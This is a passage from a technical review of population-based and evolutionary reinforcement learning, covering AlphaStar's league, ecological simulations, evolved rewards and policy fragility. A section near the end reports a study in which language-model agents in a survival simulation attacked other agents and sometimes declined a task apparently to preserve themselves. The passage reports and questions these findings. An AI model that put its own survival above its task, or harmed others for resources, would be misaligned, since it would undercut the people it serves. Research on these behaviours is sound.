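3. Use the table to calculate how often to play each policy, for instance by finding a Nash equilibrium between the policies in the set.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn in those proportions.
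5. Add it to the set and return to step 2.

The "oracle" is the training procedure in step 4, which ideally returns the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the reply is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. The method therefore finds the equilibrium after adding two policies, while fictitious self-play only approaches it gradually.

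In a complex game, the oracle is a reinforcement-learning run that may miss the best reply, so the set can look unbeatable only because training failed to find a strategy that beats it. The table also grows quickly, with more than 400,000 pairs for 900 policies.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build an army and fight, usually for about ten minutes, and each can see only part of the map. Each of the game's three races has its own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as having many cycles of strategies and counter-strategies.

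All the agents started from networks trained to imitate human games, then learned by policy gradient from wins and losses. The league had twelve learning agents of three types and stored frozen copies of them, which Vinyals and colleagues call players. It had created almost 900 players after 44 days.

| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Other main agents and all past players | Never |
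| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | After each stored copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after each stored copy |

The main agents are meant for use, so they have to cope with every opponent in the league. A main exploiter searches for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter searches for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at defending itself. The league stores a copy of an exploiter when it beats all its targets in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. The main agents then have to learn to beat that copy.

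A learning agent *A* meets a stored player *B* with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The usual choice for *f* is (1 − *x*)^*k*, where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and *k* sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. The alternative is *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength. The table shows how an agent would divide its games among three opponents, with *k* = 2.

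| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal choice | Favour hard opponents | Favour similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 22% | 72% |
| 5% | 33% | 78% | 14% |

Choosing opponents with equal probability wastes games on those the agent already beats. The agent may also never learn to counter a rare strategy that defeats it, since losing to one player in 900 hardly affects its average result. Favouring hard opponents makes that player one of those it faces most often. But an agent that loses almost every game learns little from the results, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use the second rule.

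Main agents played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.

#### Ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter runs with one map and one race. The first comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. On its Elo scale, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in elite bot scores 603. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

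| Opponents during training | Elo | Worst result against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, chosen equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, chosen by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half chosen by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by self-play alone was only 21 points behind one trained with the best method, but it lost to some of its own earlier versions more often than it won. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower. Combining the two prevented forgetting and kept learning fast.

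Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A separate measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35%, and then to 62%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the leagues with exploiters trained more agents and practised against players similar to some of the test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full training run.

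Human data mattered even more. An agent trained without it reached an Elo of 149, compared with 936 for one trained only by imitation and 1,540 for one that used human data throughout training. Selection among opponents can only favor strategies that some agent has already discovered, and random exploration rarely finds a plan that requires thousands of correct actions.

#### Results and remaining weaknesses

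The final agents played anonymously on the game's official online ladder and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, while the network trained only by imitation had ranked above 84%. Within the league, the least exploitable mixture of players consisted mostly of recent ones. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have kept returning to this mixture.

However, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the ladder matches don't show how AlphaStar would do against someone who could study it, since its opponents didn't know whom they were playing. An agent can perform well on average and still have weaknesses that only repeated play would expose. Ding evaluates agents for two-player fighting games by their exploitability as well as their Elo ratings.

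### When varied opponents are not enough

A smaller league doesn't necessarily work. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent for a single race, processing training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few unit types.

The exploiters were part of the problem because they were repeatedly reset to the imitation network while the main agent kept improving. Training a single exploiter between resets would have taken more than ten days with AlphaStar's number of training steps, and an exploiter trained for fewer steps was too weak to expose any flaws in the main agent.

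Han and colleagues gave some exploiters a better start by initializing them from six networks, each trained to imitate human games with a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that could still beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. The league then produced more varied strategies, and after 57 days its agents won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. The exploiters don't explain all of the wins, since the new system also used a more stable update and hand-written rules to guide learning. The failed attempts show that giving agents different roles doesn't guarantee different strategies.

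It is also unclear how much variety helps in cooperative tasks, where agents may learn habits that work only with their training partners. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested this with two flying observers that spot moving targets and two drones that catch them. In their baseline, each agent learned by PPO alongside the same partners, which were also learning. In the alternative, each agent had three policies, each trained by a different algorithm, and the program randomly chose one per agent for each episode.

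| Method | Reward with usual partners (standard deviation) | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners | 125 (142) | 129 (154) |
| Rotating partners | 153 (157) | 175 (180) |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the difference isn't statistically significant, because the standard deviations are large and overlap. They suggest that partners that are still learning already provide enough variety. This is possible, since the baseline did no worse with an unfamiliar partner.

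But overlapping standard deviations don't settle whether two averages differ. If these are deviations between independent episodes, about 106 episodes per method would be enough to make the 45-point gap significant at the 5% level. Even then, the gap might reflect one lucky training run, and the paper doesn't report how many runs it compared. The result therefore doesn't show whether rotation helps. Rotation also required three times as many training steps in total, because each of the three policies had to be trained separately.

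The two findings don't contradict each other, because StarCraft is competitive and the drone task is cooperative. Training in a league protects an agent against opponents that search for its weaknesses, which a cooperative partner has no reason to exploit. Variety may therefore help more in competition, although no experiment here compares the two settings directly.

### Choosing partners

How agents are paired can also change which behaviour is stable. Russell and colleagues studied this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every agent learns by REINFORCE. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating and plays a fixed number of rounds. After each round, a rule determines whether it keeps its partner or gets a new one at random.

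If pairs always stay together or always separate, the average dynamics lead the whole population to defect. The agents can't remember what their partners did, so they can't reward cooperation even in a lasting partnership. The outcome can change under a rule called Out-for-Tat, which keeps a pair together only if both cooperated.

Suppose there are two rounds, and the first partner cooperates with probability *y*. The average of *y* in the population is μ. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. If the agent cooperates, it keeps a partner who also cooperated and replaces one who defected. Its second partner then cooperates with average probability

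$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot y+(1-y)\,\mu\big]=\mu+\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\mu^2=\mu+\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Cooperating therefore raises the chance of a cooperative second partner by the variance of *y*. If all agents cooperate equally often, keeping a partner is no better than drawing a new one. Let *b* be the benefit of meeting a cooperator and *c* the cost of cooperating in a round. Added over both rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

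$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)-2c$$

With the earlier payoffs, *b* is 3 and *c* is 0.1, so the variance has to exceed 0.067. If half the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half cooperate 80% of the time, the variance is 0.09 and cooperation increases. If everyone cooperates 50% of the time, the average is the same but the variance is zero, and cooperation declines. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so two-round cooperation requires *b* > 8*c*. (Russell and colleagues give *b* > 4*c*, which is necessary but not strict enough.) Longer episodes relax this condition.

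The opposite rule gives the same advantage over two rounds. It keeps a pair together only if both defected, so cooperators always get a new partner.

Defection is still stable against a small group of cooperators. If 5% of agents almost always cooperate and the rest almost always defect, the variance is about 0.048, which is too low for cooperation to spread. With 10% it is about 0.09, which is enough. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, no number of cooperators would be enough. But universal cooperation isn't stable either, because it removes the variance that made cooperating worthwhile. On average, a population that starts with enough variance becomes more cooperative and then settles into a mixture of policies.

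Random learning updates can supply the missing variance. Russell and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, with an initial policy variance of 0.05. Cooperation should have declined at first according to the formula, but both selective rules eventually produced one cluster of cooperators and another of defectors. When every agent started at exactly 50%, a higher learning rate let a cooperative cluster form, because lucky and unlucky episodes pushed the agents' policies further apart. With a low learning rate, the policies stayed closer to the average dynamics, which favour defection.

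## Simulated worlds in which agents survive and reproduce

The population methods described so far all used a score, such as food, a win rate or an Elo rating, to decide which agents to copy. Some simulated worlds have no score, and an agent reproduces only if it stays alive and gathers enough resources to do so.

Fitness then depends on survival as well as food. Suppose an offspring costs 20 units of food and takes the same route as its parent. Foragers on route C gather 4 units a day, so each has 0.2 offspring a day, but predators kill 15% of them daily. Foragers on route B gather 2 units and have 0.1 offspring a day, but 2% of them die daily. The route-C group grows by 0.05 per member per day and the route-B group by 0.08. If both groups start at the same size, route B has twice as many foragers as route C after about 23 days, although training by return would have picked route C.

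Researchers have built worlds like this since the early 1990s. The organisms in Thomas Ray's Tierra were short computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Avida placed self-copying programs on a two-dimensional grid. It could also give them extra processor time for completing specified calculations, which reintroduced a kind of score. The agents in Larry Yaeger's Polyworld had simple vision and neural networks. They had to eat to survive, and could also fight and mate.

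### An ecosystem with no reward

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger world, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. They describe it as an ecological game. A standard model of a multi-agent game has states, actions, rules for how the state changes, and a reward for each agent. An ecological game leaves out the reward and adds a function that lists which agents are alive and who their parents are.

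The largest version is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. Used water returns to the ground and flows downhill, while used energy disappears and new energy slowly builds up on uneaten biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, because a dead agent leaves its biomass in the cell where it died. An agent that runs out of a resource quickly loses health, and damage from ageing eventually kills the rest.

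An agent can reproduce only if it has enough spare biomass to give to its offspring, which appears in the cell behind it. The offspring inherits its parent's network parameters, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The first agents have random parameters. Each network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, which don't change during the agent's life, and has no memory. The program doesn't compute gradients, rank agents or divide them into separate generations, so parents and offspring compete for the same food.

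Mutations can be too small or too large for a population to survive. In a world of 256 by 256 cells, useful new behaviour appeared in at least three of four runs when the standard deviation of the mutations was between 0.006 and about 0.08. At 0.003, populations failed to develop new behaviour and died out. They also died out at 0.3, presumably because offspring no longer behaved much like the parents that had survived.

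### Gathering food far from water

The first experiments compared agents with and without a compass that showed which of four directions they faced. All the agents could sense their own resources and the contents of their cell. They lived in a world that Bejjani and colleagues call Beach, which has sea and dry land.

In one run without a compass, all the agents on land had died of thirst by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent from the water wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, which moved its biomass from the sea to the land. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass was on land, where no agent could live for long, and the population died out at around step 185,000.

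Populations with a compass began the same way, but some lineages started to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. This doesn't necessarily require memory, since a network could steer its agent inland when the agent has plenty of water and toward the sea when it is running low. In one run, these agents had cleared the whole beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived for the full 2 million.

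Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour "mining". They counted a run as successful if the uneaten biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. The table gives the number of runs, out of four, in which mining appeared or the population died out.

| Cells per side | Compass: mining | Compass: died out | No compass: mining | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
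| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The shape of the land also affects whether agents learn to mine. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and agents with a compass learned to mine in all four runs. No rule that simple works around a lake or a channel. Mining appeared in two of four lake runs and three of four channel runs, and the populations in the remaining runs died out.

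Four runs per setting is few, so Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 more detailed comparisons in worlds with 128 or 512 cells per side. Among populations that had survived to a given time, those in the larger world died out at 0.04 times the rate of those in the smaller one. They also started mining at six times the rate. The compass had effects of 0.03 times and 35 times. (One sentence in the paper says that mining comes sooner in smaller worlds, but this analysis shows the opposite.)

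#### Why larger worlds do better

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds look more reliable only because they average over many local accidents. They compared 4 worlds with 512 cells per side, 16 with 256 and 64 with 128. Each group had the same total area and the same number of starting agents. Agents with a compass learned to mine in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. They conclude that a world's size changes the ecology itself.

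The test rules out simple averaging, but a simple explanation remains possible. Only one lineage has to discover mining, because its descendants can then spread across the whole world. If a small world has a 50% chance of making the discovery, a connected world made of 16 such areas has a 99.998% chance that at least one of them does. Survivors can also resettle an area where everyone has died. If agents in each area search independently, a world 16 times as large should discover mining about 16 times as fast, but the measured ratio was only 6. The comparison is rough, since a larger world also needs more miners to clear a tenth of its land.

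Another test supports the idea that learning to mine depends on how many agents the world can feed. In a world with 256 cells per side, mining appeared as often in runs that started with 128 agents as in runs that started with 8,192. All the runs reached a similar population within 50,000 steps because resources limited its size. Adding biomass raised that limit, and mining then appeared more consistently.

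### Vision and attack

In a second set of experiments, agents lived in an all-water world and could attack. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker and left their resources where they died. In some populations, agents could see the seven-by-seven square of cells around them, while in others they were blind and had only the compass and resource sensors.

| Cells per side | Population: vision | Population: blind | Attacks per 100 actions: vision | Attacks per 100 actions: blind | Kills per attack: vision | Kills per attack: blind |
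|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The attack figures for blind agents in the smallest world leave out one run, whose dying population had an extreme attack rate.

Vision made foraging more efficient. In a world with 512 cells per side, agents with vision spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for blind agents. The population with vision was 1.3 times as large as the blind population in the smallest world and 2.8 times as large in the largest. The gap widened mostly because the density of blind agents fell from 5 to 2 per 100 cells as the world grew, while the density of agents with vision stayed at about 6. Blind agents tended to gather in the corners, and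 a larger world has no more corners than a small one.

In the larger worlds, vision also made attacks much more accurate, but it didn't make killing more common. Multiplying the two averages for the largest world gives about 1.1 kills per 100 actions with vision and 1.6 without. In the smallest world, blind agents killed more per attack than sighted ones, probably because they stood in dense clusters where one attack could hit several agents.

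There is better evidence that selection shaped attacking. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage of an attack, so that it no longer killed a healthy agent at once, later populations attacked less and grew larger. Attacking declined when it brought less benefit, although agents had never been rewarded for it. The benefit may not have been food alone, since the figures cover kills and don't show whether the killer ate what its victim left behind.

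Runs with vision also had more similar average populations. In worlds with 512 cells per side, the averages in the four runs ranged from 16,200 to 16,560 with vision, and from 5,448 to 10,354 without. Runs generally differed less in larger worlds, but with vision, the four runs in the largest world differed by about 11% of their average, compared with 2% in the next largest, because one run had a smaller population.

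### Inheriting a reward instead of a behaviour

Each agent in this ecosystem follows a rule that stays fixed for life. If the food moves, an agent can't learn the new location, and the population adapts only when a suitable mutation arises. Learning within a lifetime is faster, but it needs a reward, which the world doesn't supply. Selection can provide one indirectly if each agent inherits a reward function and learns from it.

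David Ackley and Michael Littman introduced such a system in 1991. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes each agent as having two neural networks, an action network that chooses what to do and an evaluation network that judges how good the agent's situation is. Evolution sets the starting parameters of both. During the agent's life, the evaluation network stays fixed and its output trains the action network. Selection therefore acts on both what an agent can do at birth and what it will learn to do. In Capture the Flag, agents also learned from internal rewards shaped by selection, but a program selected the agents by their chances of winning.

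Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg later gave a definition of the best reward to inherit. In the version that Abrantes and colleagues use, it is

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,h \sim \langle \mathcal{L}(R),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h, E)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, not a single return. The agent uses the learning method 𝓛 to increase *R* in the environment *E*, *h* is the history of its policy as it learns, and *F* is the fitness that this history produces. Under this definition, how good *R* is depends only on that fitness.

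The best reward therefore depends on both the world and how the agent learns. For a learner that immediately found the best possible policy, no reward would do better than fitness itself. Real learners have short lives and limited experience, so a different reward may give them higher fitness.

#### Why the reward usually names a proxy

A proxy is something that usually correlates with fitness but is easier to detect, such as food. In the opening example, a route-C forager lives 6.7 days on average, long enough for about seven meals but only 1.3 births. A forager rewarded for births would have almost nothing to learn from before it died, and the reward would come days after the meals that made the birth possible. A reward for eating comes every day, right after the action that earned it.

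But this reward would also teach the forager to take route C, which has more food and more danger, even though foragers on route B leave more descendants. Selection could correct this by favouring foragers whose inherited reward also includes a penalty for injury or for the smell of predators. Evolved rewards may therefore have several parts, each a proxy for a different condition of survival.

A proxy only has to work in the conditions that past generations lived in. If sweet fruit has always been red, a reward for redness and a reward for sweetness produce the same number of descendants, so selection doesn't favor either one. Their effects differ once a poisonous red fruit appears.

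### A reward for surviving relatives

Abrantes and colleagues took a different approach, which was to skip the evolution of rewards and write a reward that tracks fitness directly. They start from a measure of kinship, *k*, the fraction of genes that two agents share. While agent *i* is alive, its reward at each step is the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself:

$$r_t^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive at}\ t+1} k(g^i, g^j)$$

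An agent with two living children, each sharing half its genes, earns 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 per step if it has no other living relatives. When the agent dies, it receives a last reward equal to the discounted sum of its kinship with everyone alive at each later step. This last reward is needed because, as for an ordinary learning agent, all reward would otherwise end at death. The learning method estimates it from the predicted future rewards of the surviving relatives, so the program doesn't have to wait for those later steps to calculate it.

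The main experiment used a 50-by-50 grid, where an agent consumed one unit of food per step and died after 50 steps at most. Each run began with five founders that had different genes. Agents could attack their neighbours, and a killer took half of its victim's food. Offspring inherited their parent's genes without mutation, and all members of a family used the same network. Reproduction determined how many relatives an agent had, but all improvements in behaviour came from Q-learning.

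In the first of four stages, agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second, they gathered enough food to reproduce, so they met and killed more of their own relatives. In the third, they stopped attacking relatives and lived longer. The program gave each agent its degree of kinship with every neighbour it could see, so agents only had to learn how to use this information.

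In the last stage, old agents let younger relatives eat them. An agent aged 45 can no longer reproduce and has about five steps left to live. Half of its food may help a relative produce another offspring, which could live for 50 steps, so the reward for surviving relatives can outweigh the few steps the old agent gives up. To check this, Abrantes and colleagues prevented attacks within one family, and the family became smaller than when they allowed them. Before the fourth stage, preventing these attacks made the family larger, which suggests that the earlier killings did not benefit it.

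Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with the evolution strategy CMA-ES. These families learned to sweep diagonally across the world, stepping only on cells where the food had fully regrown. This worked when a family was alone in the world. But when the best two families from each method shared a world, those trained with the kinship reward quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction. This is weak evidence about evolution in general, because CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that change and scales poorly to large networks. Even the smaller network used in this comparison had 23,616 parameters.

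A proxy was useful even with a reward this close to fitness. For some runs, including the one with the clearest four stages, Abrantes and colleagues replaced the count of relatives with the food those relatives collected. The two are almost equivalent in this world, because a larger family gathers more food. Food gives faster feedback, since a family that forages badly takes a while to starve. The original reward produced the same four stages, but more slowly and with setbacks when one family learned faster than the others.

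### Rewards that change from mother to daughter

A proxy reward that was once harmless can become fatal when the world changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) deliberately created this situation to test whether a population could adjust its own reward in time. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated 3D world with edible plants. They can starve, be bitten by other Ents or die of old age. Two Ents produce an offspring if they touch while one is ready to become a mother.

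Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \theta_{\text{food}}\,f + \theta_{\text{birth}}\,b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\,p + \theta_{\text{coin}}\,\Delta c + \dots$$

The symbols *f*, *b*, *p* and Δ*c* stand for food eaten, offspring, pain and coins gained, and the dots stand for three other things that Ents can exchange. The initial weights were 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for coins. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. When 10 coins appeared every 10 seconds, collecting them did no visible damage.

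The method for changing the weights, called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), adjusts all of them except the weight for pain. An Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the rewards it has earned with this record. If it has earned more than expected from coins, for instance, its offspring inherits a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If it has earned less, both go down.

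The mother's experience determines the direction of these changes, so they are not random mutations. Selection acts through the number of offspring, since Ents that never become mothers don't pass on any weights. Suppose four mothers collect 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins and have 3, 2, 2 and 1 daughters. The mothers' average is 2.5 coins. If each daughter collects as many as her mother did, the daughters' average is 17/8, or about 2.1. The change in the average is the covariance term of the Price equation, which is negative here because collecting coins reduces the number of offspring.

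All the Ents in this system share a single network, which PPO trains continuously on their combined experience, so behaviour itself doesn't pass from mother to daughter. A change in one family's weights therefore slightly influences the whole population, and Bailey compares the overall effect to a majority vote.

#### The coin test

Bailey first kept the network fixed and varied the supply of coins. Populations survived when up to 30 coins fell every 10 seconds, but always died out with 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins. In the main test, the supply started at 10 and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. The runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. In the table, "body genes" are inherited traits such as size and lifespan, which could mutate in some runs.

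| What could change | Survived, slower rise | Survived, faster rise | Average time to extinction, slower / faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6,192 / 5,020 s |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4,940 / 3,920 s |
| Network | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9,970 / 7,925 s |
| Network and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8,930 / 5,940 s |
| Network and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 | – |
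| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | – / 7,340 s |

With fixed reward weights, learning delayed extinction but never prevented it. The reward included a penalty for dying early, so collecting fewer coins might have earned more reward overall. But the populations died out before the network found such a policy, and they had no second attempt. When the reward weights could change, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations, while the weights for food and births hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

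When body genes could also change, the Ents under the slower rise became smaller and shorter-lived, and their population grew so large that it could collect nearly all the coins and still survive. Under the faster rise, every population died out. Bailey suggests that harmful gene combinations reduced the population before the weights had time to adjust.

#### Vitamins and poisons

In a further test, coins directly affected health. When they acted as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, all 12 populations survived and the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1. Coins replaced food as the main proxy, and the weight for food dropped to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, because the Ents now lived largely on vitamins.

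When coins acted as a weak poison and their supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived and their weight for coins fell to 0.01. With a strong poison and a fast rise, all 12 died out before their weight for coins could fall far enough. The trial changed both the strength of the poison and the speed of the rise, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Bailey also trained Ents in a world without coins, starting with a weight of 0.001. When ordinary coins appeared later, the weight stayed near zero, but when vitamins appeared, it rose to 1 after about 15,000 seconds. With this kind of evolved reward, a population can start to value something new only if the designer has already included a term for it in the formula.

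These experiments are good evidence that changing the reward can save a population when learning with a fixed reward can't. They don't show that the mother's experience has to guide the change, because no baseline altered the weights at random and relied on selection to keep the useful changes. Bailey also cautions against inferring a population's purpose from its weights. If the weight for food rose to its maximum, the benefit might come from starving out a rival species that competes for space, and one couldn't tell this from the weight alone.

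### Language models placed in a survival world

Agents built on language models can also forage, fight and reproduce in a simulated world, but their behaviour has a different origin. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for food. Agents moved on a 30-by-30 grid and died when their energy ran out. Finding a food source added 50 units of energy, and reproducing used 150. The instructions listed the possible actions but gave no goal.

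In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to the other agent in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero.

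The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, so the effect of the wording is uncertain.

In another test, agents were told to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only 33% of trials when the path crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even when the path crossed poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the agents were warned that they would "die soon" if they stepped on the poison, and they couldn't collect the treasure once dead. A model might therefore have avoided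 the poison even if it was only pursuing the task.

Selection in the simulated world can't have produced any of this behaviour. All agents in a run used the same model, and its parameters never changed, so the agents that reproduced had no better network to pass on than those that died. The two-agent test also didn't last several generations. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the model's training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They also told agents in the prompt that an agent could die and could "attack and kill" others for energy, which may have helped bring out the behaviour. They report similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack and eliminate", but they kept the warning about death.

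This study differs from the ecosystem of Bejjani and colleagues in its starting point. Their first agents had random networks, so the ability to return to water had to come from mutation and selection. With a language model, researchers would need to record how the first generation behaves, let a trait such as the instructions vary and pass to offspring, and look for changes in later generations. They could measure how much of any change was due to selection by repeating the run with parents chosen at random.

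## Whether selection makes an individual agent's behaviour steady

Selection by reward keeps agents that did well in the episodes used to score them. These agents may still fail after the next training update or a slight change to their parameters, and another random seed may produce an agent that behaves quite differently. Selection can make agents less sensitive to parameter changes, but only if it scores them with enough noise added to their parameters.

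### From one update to the next

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how far a single update can change an agent's return. They took 600 policies for a simulated robot, trained with PPO, TD3 or SAC. The last two methods use a critic to improve the policy. They made 1,000 separate updates to each policy's original parameters, each with a different batch of data, and ran each updated policy for 1,000 steps.

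For some policies, up to about 10% of these updates cut the return to half its most common value or less. Other policies with a similar average return varied much less. In one pair of hopping robots with similar returns, the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the steadier one hopped upright.

The failures were sudden. A robot that failed after an update usually earned reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep. Walking robots then fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah robots got stuck in positions that earned little, although some recovered.

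Chaotic movement may explain why a tiny update can have such a large effect. Suppose a parameter change of size δ creates a difference in the robot's position that grows as δ*e*^(λ*t*), where *t* is the number of steps. The difference becomes large after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. With a discount factor of γ, the return can then change by about

$$\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda}=\delta^{(-\ln\gamma)/\lambda}$$

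With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.1, so making a parameter change 1,000 times smaller only halves the possible change in return. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a bound with the same exponent. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that the return can vary so irregularly with the parameters that it has no gradient to estimate.

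Some apparent roughness in the reward landscape is only sampling noise. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that a simulated humanoid's reward landscape looked very noisy with few samples but well behaved with many. Sampling noise can't explain the swings that Rahn and colleagues found, though, because their simulator and policies were deterministic. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) also found swings in an agent that learned by imitating recorded behaviour instead of from reward. The agent could gain or lose more than half of the maximum reward during training.

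### Between random seeds

Rahn and colleagues also blended the parameters of pairs of policies, as Hoy and colleagues did with language models. In each environment, Rahn's group tested 100 blends for each of 500 pairs from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs. They counted a blend as a collapse if its average return, under slight parameter noise, was less than 10% of the lower return in the pair. Blends between runs often collapsed, but blends within a run almost never did, even in examples where at least 100,000 updates separated the two policies.

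Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours, which is plausible, but the collapses don't prove it. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, so two networks can behave identically even if averaging their parameters produces a useless network. The language models that Hoy and colleagues blended started from the same pretrained parameters, which largely avoids this problem.

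Runs with different random seeds can also earn similar returns through different behaviour, as when evolution strategies (ES) trained humanoids that walked sideways or backwards. When learners copy one another, the agents within a run become more alike, but a different behaviour can spread in a second run.

### A narrow peak and a broad plateau

Selection has its clearest effect on how steady an agent's behaviour is under small parameter changes. Evolution strategies (ES) score a parameter setting by the average return of slightly altered copies, so a setting scores well only if nearby settings do too.

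Suppose a network has one parameter. The reward is 10 when the parameter is within 0.1 of one value, 8 when it is within 1 of a second value far away, and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the average reward for parameters drawn from a Gaussian centred on each of the two values.

| Noise σ | Peak of height 10 | Plateau of height 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
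| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The plateau becomes the better choice once σ exceeds about 0.08. If the network had ten parameters that all had to stay within the same limits, this threshold would fall to about 0.04, because any one of them could push a copy off the peak.

ES can miss the plateau even though the cloud's average is higher there. If the cloud starts on the peak with σ = 0.1, it would stay on the peak, because moving in either direction lowers its average and no copy lands near the plateau. In a population with some members on each, those on the plateau would win out, because more of their offspring would keep their parents' reward.

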